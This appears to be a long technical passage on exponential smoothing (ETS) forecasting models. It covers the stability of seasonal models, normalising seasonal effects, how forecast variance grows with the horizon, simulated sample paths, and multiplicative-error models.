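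The usual limits have a different purpose from stability. The weights on the old state and the new observation sum to one for any α, including 1.5 and −0.5, and restricting α to the range from 0 to 1 ensures that neither weight is negative. SAS's documentation, *Forecasting Process Details*, calls this range intuitive only because the weights sum to one. Snyder offered a better justification, in which the forecast error consists of a permanent and a transient part. With α = 1.5, a forecast error of 10 would have a permanent part of 15 and a transient part of −5, which is hard to interpret as a division of the error. Snyder showed that a general restriction based on this decomposition reduces to the common limits for the level, trend and seasonal methods.

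In the textbook section *Estimation and model selection*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos say the wider limits stop the distant past from continuing to affect forecasts. They add that these limits are usually looser than the traditional ones; the exceptions are seasonal models.

### Why seasonal models always have an eigenvalue of 1

Take any seasonal model from the linear family, lower its level by 1 and raise every seasonal effect by 1. Let v stand for this set of changes. It has no effect on the next forecast, which adds the level to one seasonal effect, so w′v = 0. Nor does F alter v, because moving the seasonal effects one place along the queue makes no difference when all the changes are equal. Hence

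D v = F v − g (w′v) = v

D therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 for every choice of α, β and γ, and the standard seasonal models are never stable.

In the quarterly example, one forecaster might start with a level of 100 and effects of +10, −5, −15 and +10, and another with a level of 90 and effects of +20, +5, −5 and +20. Both make the same forecasts, see the same errors and apply the same corrections, so their levels still differ by 10 after a century of data. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald say that the model is not "observable", meaning that the data cannot determine all its states.

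Even if the seasonal effects sum to zero at the start, their sum drifts. Each shock changes only one effect, by γε_t, so the average effect moves by γε_t/m. After n periods, this average has a standard deviation of γσ√n/m around its starting value. Part of the movement in the series' overall level thus ends up in the seasonal effects. Apart from any change in slope, the long-run response of the overall level to a shock is α + γ/m rather than α.

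The forecasts are unaffected because the drift in the seasonal effects and the shortfall in the level cancel. A forecast h periods ahead is w′F^{h−1}x_t, and adding v to the states changes it by w′F^{h−1}v, which is zero at every horizon. Adding v does not change the forecast variance either. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald generalize from this case and call a model forecastable if each eigenvalue of D is either smaller than 1 in absolute value or has an eigenvector that affects no forecast.

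*Solution to exercises* (Blaconá, Andreozzi and Magnano, 2012), which works through problems from the 2008 book, uses a slightly different definition. It requires the weights on past observations to have a finite total size and the contribution of the starting states to settle to a constant. The two definitions disagree about the level model with α = 0, where the forecast always equals the starting level. This model passes the test based on weights but fails the test based on eigenvectors, because the starting level never stops affecting the forecast. At α = 2, the contribution of the starting level changes sign every period, so the model fails both tests.

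### When the usual limits fail

No standard seasonal model is stable, but suitable parameters can make one forecastable. ETS(A,N,A) is forecastable when γ > 0, α + γ < 2 and α > −γ/m. These conditions always hold when α and γ are between 0 and 1.

Adding a slope changes this. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald derived a complicated upper limit for β that also covers damped trends. Without damping, and with α and γ positive and summing to less than 2, it simplifies to

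β < (2 − α − γ)(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the smallest positive angle that satisfies α cot(θ/2) + γ cot(mθ/2) = 0. This angle is always less than 2π/m, so longer seasonal cycles require smaller values of β. The usual limits would allow β up to 0.3 in every cell of the following table, which is for α = 0.3.

| | Quarterly data (m = 4) | Monthly data (m = 12) | Weekly data (m = 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
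| Largest β when γ = 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| Largest β when γ = 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

In a long seasonal cycle, the seasonal pattern rises and falls slowly enough for a responsive slope to follow it. The slope and the seasonal effects then both react to the same movement, and their corrections can amplify each other. With monthly data and α = 0.3, β = 0.15 and γ = 0.6, an error in the starting states grows by about 18% a year. With weekly data and α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, it grows by only about 2% a year, which can be too slow to notice.

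Quarterly models are always forecastable under the traditional equations, where γ* lies between 0 and 1 and so γ < 1 − α. Jiang and colleagues instead let γ itself range from 0 to 1, as Hyndman, Akram and Archibald did in their comparison. With this wider range, even quarterly models can fail to be forecastable, for example when α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.9.

Gardner reported that trouble usually occurs when a parameter is close to a boundary, or when the trend or seasonal parameter is larger than the level parameter. He advised scepticism about values near a boundary in any seasonal model. Blyth Archibald had found that, in the method with seasonal ratios, some values near a boundary pass the test for the additive model but give some older observations more weight than recent ones.

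A forecaster can avoid the formula by computing the eigenvalues of D, ignoring the one that is always 1, and checking the rest. The check seldom fails when β is small. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald fitted a seasonal trend model to eight series with changing seasonal patterns, including electricity production, wine sales and building permits, and required only that the model be stable. The estimates of γ ranged from 0.25 to 0.78, but no estimate of β exceeded 0.0081.

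### Normalising the seasonal effects

Keeping the sum of the seasonal effects at zero solves this problem. In 1982, Roberts proposed a scheme that adds γ(1 − 1/m)ε_t instead of γε_t to the current season's effect and subtracts γε_t/m from every other effect. The level's smoothing parameter becomes α + γ/m to offset these reductions and keep the forecasts unchanged. In the quarterly example, this is 0.3 + 0.1/4 = 0.325. After the two shocks of +6 and −2, the states are as follows.

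| | Standard | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 105.5 | 105.6 |
| Slope | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| First-quarter effect | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Second-quarter effect | −5.2 | −5.3 |
| Third-quarter effect | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| Fourth-quarter effect | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Sum of effects | 0.4 | 0 |
| Forecast for the third quarter | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Because the seasonal effects sum to zero, the model needs only m − 1 of them, and the last follows by subtraction. A constant can no longer move between the level and the seasonal effects, and the eigenvalue of 1 disappears. The other eigenvalues do not change, so the normalised model is stable whenever the corresponding standard model is forecastable. Trigonometric seasonality does not need normalising, because its waves already sum to zero over a full cycle.

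Because α shifts between the two versions, the usual limits exclude different models in each. For Australian sales of fortified wine, the normalised model had α = 0.051 and γ = 0.726. If the data are monthly, the equivalent standard model has α = 0.051 − 0.726/12, or about −0.01. A program that kept α above zero in the standard version could not reproduce those forecasts exactly.

McKenzie had drawn a practical conclusion from the same equivalence in *Renormalization of Seasonals in Winters' Forecasting Systems* (1986). Normalising with every observation is never necessary in the additive model, because a change in the smoothing parameters achieves the same result. For users who want to correct the states only occasionally, Archibald and Koehler (2003), in *Normalization of seasonal factors in Winters’ methods*, supplied a running total:

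C_t = C_{t-1} + γ ε_t / m

At any time, the forecaster can add C_t to the level and subtract it from every seasonal effect. In the example C_t is 0.1, which accounts for all the differences in the table. For seasonal ratios, Archibald and Koehler found that two earlier normalising schemes gave different forecasts from each other and from the standard method. They derived a version that leaves the forecasts unchanged.

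Correcting the seasonal effects without the level can do more harm than leaving both alone. Lawton showed in *How should additive Holt–Winters estimates be corrected?* (1998) that the standard method estimates the trend correctly but the level and seasonal effects poorly. According to Gardner, Lawton also examined the common practice of resetting only the seasonal effects from time to time. This biases every forecast until the level has adjusted, and the bias was serious in one of Lawton's examples.

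Hyndman, Akram and Archibald called the usual Holt-Winters equations "fundamentally flawed" because of the instability. That is too harsh for a user who needs only forecasts, which the instability does not affect. The instability matters more to someone who reads the level as seasonally adjusted sales, though large errors seem to be uncommon. Archibald and Koehler compared the two versions on 401 monthly series from a 1982 forecasting competition and found discrepancies of more than 5% in the level, trend and seasonal effects in 12 of them.

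## How forecast variance grows with the horizon

A point forecast is calculated by setting every future shock to zero. But a new shock occurs in each period between the forecast origin and the target, changing the level and perhaps the slope and seasonal effects. For the linear models, adding up the effects of these shocks gives the exact variance of the forecast error at any horizon.

### From one shock to many

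Let n be the forecast origin, so that the forecaster knows the states x_n. The next observation is

y_{n+1} = w′x_n + ε_{n+1}

and its shock changes the states to x_{n+1} = F x_n + g ε_{n+1}. Substituting these states into the observation equation for period n + 2 gives

y_{n+2} = w′F x_n + w′g ε_{n+1} + ε_{n+2}

and repeating the step gives

y_{n+3} = w′F² x_n + w′F g ε_{n+1} + w′g ε_{n+2} + ε_{n+3}

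In each line, the term with x_n is the point forecast and the rest is the forecast error. The multiplier on a shock depends only on how long before the target period the shock arrives. For a shock that arrives j periods before it, the multiplier is

c_j = w′F^{j−1}g

Reading from right to left, g adds the shock to the states, F carries it forward j − 1 times, and w′ gives its effect on the observation. At horizon h,

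y_{n+h} = w′F^{h−1}x_n + ε_{n+h} + c_1 ε_{n+h−1} + … + c_{h−1} ε_{n+1}

The shocks are independent and each has variance σ², so the variance of the forecast error is σ² times the sum of the squared multipliers:

v_h = σ²(1 + c_1² + c_2² + … + c_{h−1}²)

The 1 comes from the shock in the target period. A weighted sum of independent normal shocks is also normal, so the point forecast and v_h together describe the whole forecast distribution.

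The same multipliers determine how much a forecaster revises later forecasts after a shock. In the earlier quarterly example, a shock of +6 raised the forecast for the next quarter by 2.1 and the forecast for the same quarter a year later by 3.6. Dividing by 6 gives c_1 = 0.35 and c_4 = 0.6. The error of a long-range forecast is therefore the sum of the revisions made to it as new data arrive, plus the last shock. A method that revises distant forecasts heavily after each shock needs wide intervals for them.

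The variance formula holds even if the shocks are not normal. In his review *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) describes how he and Yar treated the additive Holt-Winters method in 1990 without a full model, by assuming that the one-step errors were uncorrelated and writing the h-step error in terms of them. *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2001) derives exact matrix formulas for three classes of innovation model and reduces them to ordinary algebra for fifteen models that cover nine smoothing methods. The journal version is *Prediction intervals for exponential smoothing using two new classes of state space models* (Koehler, Hyndman and colleagues, 2005).

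### Growth in each model

In ETS(A,N,N), the level keeps its share of a shock forever, so c_j = α however long ago the shock arrived. SAS writes the model in this form, as the current shock plus α times every earlier one. The variance is

v_h = σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²]

It grows in a straight line. With α = 0.3, each extra period adds 9% of σ².

In ETS(A,A,N), a shock also changes the slope by β times its size, and the new slope adds this amount to the level in every later period. The multiplier is therefore c_j = α + βj. Squaring it and summing from j = 1 to h − 1 gives

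v_h = σ²[1 + (h − 1){α² + αβh + β²h(2h − 1)/6}]

At long horizons the last term dominates and the variance approaches σ²β²h³/3, so doubling a long horizon multiplies the variance by about 8 and the standard deviation by about 2.8. The current slope b_n does not appear in the formula because the uncertainty comes from changes in the slope, not from its size. A steep trend with β = 0 therefore has the same forecast variance as a series with no trend.

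Damping limits this growth. In ETS(A,Ad,N), each step shrinks the change in the slope, so

c_j = α + β(φ + φ² + … + φ^j) = α + βφ(1 − φ^j)/(1 − φ)

The multiplier levels off at α + βφ/(1 − φ). With α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and φ = 0.9, it starts at 0.345 and approaches 0.75. After a long time each further period adds almost the same amount to the variance, 0.75²σ², so growth is again linear. The closed form is

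v_h = σ²[1 + (h − 1)α² + Ah − B_h]

where

A = βφ{2α(1 − φ) + βφ}/(1 − φ)²

B_h = βφ(1 − φ^h){2α(1 − φ²) + βφ(1 + 2φ − φ^h)}/{(1 − φ)²(1 − φ²)}

B_h settles to a constant as h increases, which leaves only the two linear terms to grow.

A seasonal component adds γ to the multiplier whenever j is a multiple of the cycle length m, because in monthly data, for example, a shock in March changes the seasonal effect only for later Marches. Let h_m be the number of complete cycles in h − 1 periods. The additions to v_h/σ² are as follows.

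| Seasonal model | Addition to v_h/σ² |
|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,A) | γh_m(2α + γ) |
| ETS(A,A,A) | γh_m{2α + γ + βm(h_m + 1)} |
| ETS(A,Ad,A) | γh_m(2α + γ) + {2βγφ/(1 − φ)}{h_m − φ^m(1 − φ^{mh_m})/(1 − φ^m)} |

For monthly data, h_m is zero up to a horizon of 12, so a changing seasonal pattern adds nothing to the variance until the horizon reaches 13 months. The forecaster already has the seasonal effect for each of the first 12 months, and no shock will change it before that month arrives.

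*Forecasting with ETS models*, a textbook section, lists closed forms for the forecast variance of all six additive models. It uses σ_h for the variance but also writes the interval as the forecast plus or minus a multiple of σ_h, so a reader has to take the square root first. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald start damping one period later than the textbook, with c_j = α + β(1 + φ + … + φ^{j−1}). When σ = 10 and the horizon is 12, using the textbook's β = 0.05 in their version gives a standard deviation of 20.2 instead of 19.5. The equivalent value in their version is β = 0.045, which gives 19.5.

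### A year ahead

The next table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error, √v_h, with σ = 10, α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and φ = 0.9. The seasonal row is for quarterly data with γ = 0.1. The last row is a random walk, which is the level model with α = 1.

| Model | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 6 | h = 12 | h = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10.0 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| Damped trend | 10.0 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 19.5 | 30.4 |
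| Trend | 10.0 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 22.9 | 47.1 |
| Trend and quarterly season | 10.0 | 10.6 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 48.1 |
| Random walk | 10.0 | 14.1 | 24.5 | 34.6 | 49.0 |

Leaving aside the random walk, the three models without seasons have almost the same forecast standard deviation at two periods ahead. At 24 periods, the trend model's standard deviation is 2.7 times that of the level model, even though β is only 0.05. The seasonal component adds far less to the forecast variance than the slope does.

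For a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the point forecast. If the current level is 100 and the trend model's slope is 2, then twelve periods ahead the level model gives 100 ± 27.6, or 72 to 128, and the trend model gives 124 ± 44.8, or 79 to 169. The trend model's lower limit is well below the current level, so there is a real chance of decline even though the model forecasts steady growth. At 24 periods, its point forecast is 148 and its interval is 56 to 240. The lower limit keeps falling because the point forecast rises in proportion to h, while the width of the interval eventually rises in proportion to h^1.5.

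In all these models, the forecast variance depends on the parameters and the horizon but not on the states, so a series whose errors grow with its level needs a multiplicative model.

The multiplier 1.96 requires normal forecast errors, and Chatfield advises checking for asymmetry and heavy tails before using it. Series that cannot fall below zero and grow by percentages often have errors skewed to the right. A forecaster can fit the model to the logarithms of such a series and take antilogs of the interval's limits. The new interval is asymmetric but still has 95% probability. The antilog of the point forecast is biased because it is the median of the new distribution, not its mean.

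### Why the √h rule is usually wrong

A popular shortcut multiplies the standard deviation of the one-step errors by √h. This sets every c_j in the formula for v_h to 1, so that each past shock still counts in full, which is true only of a random walk. *An inappropriate prediction interval* (1990), a note in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, made this point and called the rule a misconception in the applied literature. In 1998, Chatfield was still warning that some software used invalid approximations of this sort.

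For the level model with α = 0.3, the rule gives a standard deviation of 34.6 at 12 periods, but the correct figure is 14.1. The 95% interval becomes 32 to 168 rather than 72 to 128. A firm that sets its safety stock from the upper limit would hold 68 units above the forecast instead of the 28 it needs.

The rule can also make intervals too narrow. With α = 1.5, which is within the stable region, the correct standard deviation at 12 periods is 50.7. For the trend model in the table, the rule overstates the standard deviation up to a horizon of 25 and understates it from 26 onwards, because the correct variance eventually grows with the cube of h, while the rule's variance grows only with h. At 60 periods the correct standard deviation is 153, about twice the rule's 77. No single correction factor could fix the rule, because whether it overstates or understates the standard deviation depends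 on the parameters and the horizon.

The inventory rule for total demand over h periods uses the same expression, but with the usual positive smoothing parameters the result is too small because the errors are correlated.

### Simulating future paths

Some models have no closed form for the variance or the interval, and some questions concern several future periods at once. Simulation handles both. The forecaster starts from the current states x_n and repeats the following steps until the horizon is reached:

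1. Draw a shock ε from a normal distribution with variance σ², or pick one at random from the model's past one-step errors.
2. Compute the simulated observation, w′x + ε.
3. Update the states to F x + g ε, using the same shock.

This produces one possible future, called a sample path. The limits of a 95% interval at each horizon are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the values simulated across thousands of paths. The software in *Forecasting with ETS models* uses 5,000 paths by default and switches to simulation automatically when no formula is available. With 5,000 paths, only about 125 lie beyond each limit, so the limits vary a little from run to run. For normal forecasts, the standard deviation of each limit across runs is about 4% of the forecast standard deviation, or roughly 0.9 units for the trend model at 12 periods.

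Picking past errors in the first step, called resampling or bootstrapping, avoids assuming that the errors are normally distributed. According to Chatfield, forecasters resample the errors rather than the observations because the errors of a good model are close to independent, whereas shuffling the observations would destroy the information about trend and correlation contained in their order.

The third step is easy to omit. Suppose the trend model has a level of 100 and a slope of 2, and the first three simulated shocks are +8, −12 and +5.

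| Step | Shock | Forecast from the updated states | Simulated value | Simulated value without updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | 102.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | −12 | 106.8 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
| 3 | +5 | 105.0 | 110.0 | 111.0 |

In the last column, the program adds each shock to the original straight-line forecasts of 102, 104 and 106. Every simulated value then has a standard deviation of 10, whatever the horizon. The correct standard deviation at 12 periods is 22.9, so an interval of ±19.6 would contain the outcome only 61% of the time instead of 95%, even if the model and its parameters were correct.

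The first version of the damped Holt-Winters program in *Exponential Smoothing with NumPyro*, a programming tutorial, fitted the data using the ordinary smoothing equations, then froze the states at the forecast origin and added noise to each forecast separately. A reader noticed that the intervals barely widened and suspected that the slight widening came entirely from uncertainty about the coefficients, because the program drew new parameters for each simulated future. The author rewrote the program so that each sampled shock also updated the level, trend and seasonal effect, and the intervals then widened as expected. The problem had not shown up during fitting because the observed data supplied the errors at that stage.

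Complete paths also contain information that a list of variances does not. If twelve monthly forecasts have 95% intervals and normal errors, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is between 5% and 46%, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated. A forecaster can estimate this chance from the share of paths that leave the intervals. Paths can also be used to forecast totals. The example in OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* fits an ETS model to Australian monthly gas production, simulates 10,000 paths and adds up the six months in each path. The sums include the correlation between the monthly errors, so no separate formula is needed.

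### What the formula leaves out

The variance v_h includes only the uncertainty from future shocks. It is calculated as if the parameters, the current states and the model were known, but it is still the usual basis for prediction intervals. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) describes the default procedure of R's ets() function, which carries future shocks through the state equations, substitutes estimates for the unknown quantities and assumes normal errors.

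Errors in the smoothing parameters affect both the forecast and the width of the interval. In the trend model, the standard deviation at 12 periods is 17.3 when β is 0.02, 22.9 when it is 0.05, and 29.0 when it is 0.08. A short series may not contain enough data to distinguish between these values. Chatfield notes that the effect of parameter uncertainty on coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. He considers the effect usually minor, but thinks it may be noticeable with fewer than about 50 observations, especially when a model with many parameters is used to forecast far ahead.

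The estimate of σ also tends to be too small, because the parameters are chosen to make the past errors small. For a trend model with two smoothing parameters and two starting states, fitted to 30 observations, the usual correction for four fitted quantities raises the estimate by 7%. This correction does not account for any earlier search among models.

Uncertainty about the starting states matters when their influence fades slowly. In the level model with α = 0.05, more than a fifth of any error in the starting level remains in the forecast after 30 observations. An error in the current slope is more harmful at long horizons. If the slope is wrong by 0.5 units per period, the undamped forecast for 12 periods ahead is wrong by 6 units, and v_h does not account for this error.

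Snyder and Grose (1996), in *Business Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, tried to account for the uncertainty from estimating the parameters and the starting states. Their method simulates n past and h future values from the fitted model, re-estimates both the parameters and the states from the past values, forecasts the future ones and records the errors. A thousand repetitions give a distribution of errors that reflects both future shocks and estimation. They compared drawing the shocks from a normal distribution, resampling past errors, and using an approximation based on calculus. They tested these on level and trend models with known parameters and between 20 and 200 observations.

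All three methods gave intervals that were too narrow on average. Normal shocks worked best, even when the true shocks had heavier tails. Snyder and Grose considered this version reliable enough for most applications with more than 30 observations. Coverage worsened as the horizon increased, though they tested only five periods. The intervals were probably still too narrow partly because the artificial series used the estimated σ, which is itself too small. The test conditions were also favourable, because the forecaster always fitted the type of model that had generated the data.

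Limits on the parameters also complicate the calculation. When the best estimate of a smoothing parameter is zero, the approximation in Snyder and Grose's study treats that zero as certain, which understates the risk. In *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) addressed the same problem for ARIMA models, seeking intervals that allow for both estimation error and the limits that stationarity and invertibility impose.

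The choice of model can matter more than all of this. Suppose a forecaster thinks the level and trend models in the example are equally likely to be right. Their forecasts for 12 periods ahead are 100 and 124, with standard deviations of 14.1 and 22.9. The combined distribution has a standard deviation of 22.5, because it includes the disagreement between the two forecasts. If the forecaster selects the level model and ignores the alternative, they will report a standard deviation of 14.1.

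Chatfield cites a more striking case from Draper's work, which compared ten econometric models of the oil price using data up to 1980. The models' forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, yet none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future within the selected model accounted for only about 20% of the total predictive variance. An interval based on only that part of the variance is less than half as wide as it should be. Oil prices after 1980 are an extreme example, and exponential smoothing models of a single sales series may disagree much less.

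Recent work still treats overly narrow prediction intervals as a common problem. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) attributes undercoverage in small samples of financial data partly to setting estimation error to zero. Its remedy is to widen each interval based on the misses of earlier ones.

A forecaster can also measure forecast errors directly instead of using the variance formula. The simplest way is to apply the method to past data from many forecast origins and calculate the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon. Chatfield found that this often works reasonably well, but the results are erratic for short series and long horizons. The standard deviations are also too small if the method's parameters were estimated from the same data. Williams and Goodman avoided this problem in 1971 by fitting the method to the early part of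 a series, forecasting the later part, then adding one observation and fitting again. For monthly counts of business telephone lines, a skewed gamma distribution fit the errors better than a normal one, so they took the limits of their prediction intervals directly from the observed errors. Such intervals include the effects of estimation and of a poorly chosen model to the extent that these affected past forecasts, but they cannot allow for a change with no precedent in the data, such as the 1973 oil crisis.

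## Errors that scale with the series: multiplicative models

In the linear models, shocks have the same typical size whether a shop sells 50 units a month or 5,000, which is seldom true of actual sales. In multiplicative-error models, each shock is a percentage of the forecast, so the prediction intervals widen and narrow with the level of the series.

### Shocks as percentages

Let μ_t be the one-step forecast for period t. The shock is now the relative error

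ε_t = (y_t − μ_t)/μ_t

which means that y_t = μ_t(1 + ε_t). The shocks are still independent with mean 0 and variance σ², but σ is a proportion. If σ = 0.1, a typical miss is 10% of the forecast. For simple exponential smoothing, μ_t is the previous level, and OTexts gives the model ETS(M,N,N) as

y_t = ℓ_{t-1}(1 + ε_t)

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1}(1 + α ε_t)

With a slope, the forecast is ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1}, and ETS(M,A,N) is

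y_t = (ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1})(1 + ε_t)

ℓ_t = (ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1})(1 + α ε_t)

b_t = b_{t-1} + β(ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) ε_t

ETS(M,A,M) adds Winters' seasonal ratios. Its equations for the level and slope are the same as in ETS(M,A,N), and the other two, which tsmodels' *tsets package* lists with the rest, are

y_t = (ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) s_{t-m}(1 + ε_t)

s_t = s_{t-m}(1 + γ ε_t)

Suppose the level is 100, the slope is 2 and the December factor is 1.2, with α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The December forecast is 102 × 1.2 = 122.4. If sales are 134.6, the relative error is +10%. The level rises to 102 × 1.03 = 105.1, the slope to 2 + 0.05 × 10.2 = 2.51, and the December factor to 1.2 × 1.01 = 1.212.

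Winters' rule gives a slightly different factor because it divides sales by the new level, 105.1, while the model divides by the old level plus the slope, 102. With the same weight of 0.1, his December factor would be 1.208. Gardner reports that Koehler, Snyder and Ord found the difference small when all three smoothing parameters are below about 0.3. They also warned that the model's version can produce negative seasonal factors unless the forecast errors vary much less than the data.

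### Same forecasts, different intervals

Replacing ε_t in the level equation of ETS(M,N,N) with its definition gives

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + α ℓ_{t-1} (y_t − ℓ_{t-1})/ℓ_{t-1} = ℓ_{t-1} + α(y_t − ℓ_{t-1})

The level cancels, leaving the ordinary updating rule, and the same happens in the larger models. The same data, starting states and smoothing parameters therefore give the same states and point forecasts with additive or multiplicative errors.

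Multiplicative-error and additive-error models give different prediction intervals. In the December example, a multiplicative-error model with σ = 0.1 has a one-step standard deviation of 12.2 units. In a month with a seasonal factor of 0.6, it would be 6.1. An additive-error model uses the same standard deviation for both months.

In practice the point forecasts usually differ too, because the two versions seldom have the same fitted parameters. Gardner called identical estimates "an improbable occurrence". Additive-error models are usually fitted by minimising squared errors, and multiplicative-error models by minimising squared relative errors. An error of 10 units counts the same at any level in the additive version, but in the multiplicative version it counts 16 times as much when the forecast is 50 as when it is 200.

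In *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), Akram, Hyndman and Ord fitted the model with additive and with multiplicative errors to annual US shipments of new freight cars. Using the first 28 years, they estimated α as 0.32 with additive errors and 0.01 with multiplicative errors. With 40 years, the estimates were 0.42 and 0.22. The multiplicative version had smaller one-step forecast errors over the following six years in both cases, but much larger ones when they used 34 years of data.

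### Variance of the level model

Under ETS(M,N,N), an observation h periods ahead is the current level multiplied by a chain of independent factors:

y_{n+h} = ℓ_n (1 + α ε_{n+1}) … (1 + α ε_{n+h−1})(1 + ε_{n+h})

Each factor has mean 1, so the mean is ℓ_n at every horizon. For the variance we need the mean of the square. The mean of (1 + α ε)² is 1 + α²σ², and the last factor contributes 1 + σ². Multiplying these and subtracting the squared mean gives

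v_h = ℓ_n²[(1 + α²σ²)^{h−1}(1 + σ²) − 1]

With ℓ_n = 100, σ = 0.1, α = 0.3 and h = 12, the standard deviation is 14.2. The additive model with shocks of 10 units gave 14.1. The two nearly agree because, when σ is small, the multiplicative formula is close to the additive one with a shock standard deviation of ℓ_nσ. If the level is 200, the multiplicative figure doubles to 28.3, while the additive one stays at 14.1.

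The two formulas diverge when relative errors are large and α is high. With ℓ_n = 100, σ = 0.3, α = 0.8 and h = 24, the standard deviation is 172 in the multiplicative model and 119 in the additive model with shocks of 30 units. Shocks compound in the multiplicative model because a rise in the level also enlarges every later shock.

### Three classes of model

Koehler and colleagues sorted fifteen models into three classes by how hard the variance is to calculate. The six linear models with constant error variance are the easiest, and the formulas in the previous section are exact for them.

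The next six keep the linear structure for the states but have multiplicative errors. They include ETS(M,N,N), ETS(M,A,N) and the versions with damping or additive seasonality. Their variance is also exact, but it has to be built up one period at a time, because the size of each future shock depends on a forecast that nobody has made yet. Let μ_h now stand for the point forecast at horizon h, and let q_h be the expected square of the one-step forecast that the forecaster will eventually make for that period. With c_j as before, the effect of a one-unit shock j periods later,

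q_1 = μ_1²

q_h = μ_h² + σ²(c_1² q_{h−1} + c_2² q_{h−2} + … + c_{h−1}² q_1)

v_h = (1 + σ²) q_h − μ_h²

The point forecasts appear in these formulas, so the slope now affects the width of the interval. Take a level of 100 with α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and σ = 0.1. Twelve periods ahead, the standard deviation is 25.8 if the slope is +2 and 20.4 if it is −2. In the additive model with shocks of 10 units, the standard deviation was 22.9 for any slope.

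The remaining three models, ETS(M,N,M), ETS(M,A,M) and ETS(M,Ad,M), multiply the level by a seasonal factor. Up to a horizon of m, the forecaster already has the factor for the target month, so the standard deviation is that factor times the standard deviation of the same model without seasons. With a slope of +2, the standard deviation twelve months ahead is 31.0 if the factor is 1.2 and 15.5 if it is 0.6.

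Beyond one full cycle, the forecast multiplies two uncertain quantities that are affected by some of the same shocks, so the true mean differs slightly from the point forecast. In this example, the difference is less than 0.1% at 13 months. Koehler and colleagues gave both exact matrix formulas and simpler approximations for this class. R's ets() function uses a linear approximation for nonlinear multiplicative models, according to *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*.

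The forecast distribution is skewed to the right because it involves a product of random factors. Even with an exact variance, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side therefore extends too far down and not far enough up. Simulated paths capture the skewness. The steps are the same as in the additive case, except that the program multiplies each shock by the current forecast.

### Division by a level near zero

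Some combinations of components fail mathematically. A multiplicative trend replaces the slope with a growth ratio, such as 1.02 for growth of 2% per period. Combined with additive errors, this gives ETS(A,M,N):

y_t = ℓ_{t-1} b_{t-1} + ε_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} b_{t-1} + α ε_t

b_t = b_{t-1} + β ε_t/ℓ_{t-1}

The last equation divides a shock in units by the level to convert it into a change in the growth ratio. Two periods ahead, that level contains a normal shock, so it has some probability of being arbitrarily close to zero. The ratio of two such quantities has infinite variance and an undefined mean. Akram and colleagues show that the problem reaches the observations three periods ahead. In models with additive errors, multiplicative seasonality and no multiplicative trend, it appears at horizon m + 2, which is 14 months for monthly data.

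Hyndman and Akram (2006), in *Some nonlinear exponential smoothing models are unstable*, found infinite forecast variance in 11 of the 30 possible models, including Winters' ratio method with additive errors. They concluded that a model with a multiplicative trend or season should also have a multiplicative error, and that a multiplicative trend should not be combined with additive seasonality. With multiplicative errors, the shock is proportional to the forecast, so the division by the level cancels in ETS(M,M,N), but an additive seasonal effect prevents this cancellation.

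Infinite variance usually causes little trouble in practice. If the level is 100, the shocks have a standard deviation of 10 and α = 0.3, the next level is 33 standard deviations away from zero, and no simulation will reach zero. But if a product sells about five units a month, with shocks of 3 units and α = 0.5, zero is only 3.3 standard deviations away after a single period. The manual for the R function *adam* offers the 19 models with finite variance as a "sensible" set. By default, ets() also drops the four of these with multiplicative trends, leaving the 15 that Koehler and colleagues covered.

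### Paths that sink toward zero

ETS(M,N,N) satisfies both rules but behaves oddly in the long run. Akram and colleagues simulated three paths of 2,000 periods, starting from a level of 10, with α = 0.3 and σ = 0.3. All three tended to decay toward zero, even though the mean forecast for the last period was still 10.

A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. Shocks that average zero in percentage terms thus lower the typical path by about α²σ²/2 per period, while a few paths that grow enormously keep the mean constant. Kakutani's theorem implies that a product of independent, identically distributed positive factors with mean 1 converges to zero with probability 1, unless the factors are constant. Replacing the normal distribution with another therefore doesn't prevent this if the factors still have mean 1.

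With the values in the simulation, the median path takes about 170 periods to halve. With σ = 0.1 it takes about 1,540 periods, or 128 years of monthly data. The drift hardly affects ordinary forecasts, but it matters to anyone who uses the model to generate long artificial series.

Akram and colleagues proposed a modified model in which a positive shock δ_t multiplies the observation and its power δ_t^α multiplies the level:

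y_t = ℓ_{t-1} δ_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} δ_t^α

Taking logarithms turns this model into ETS(A,N,N). If log δ_t is normal with mean 0, the logarithm of the level is a random walk without drift, so the median forecast stays constant and the mean forecast rises. Giving log δ_t a slightly negative mean can keep the mean forecast constant, but the median forecast then falls.

### Keeping forecasts positive

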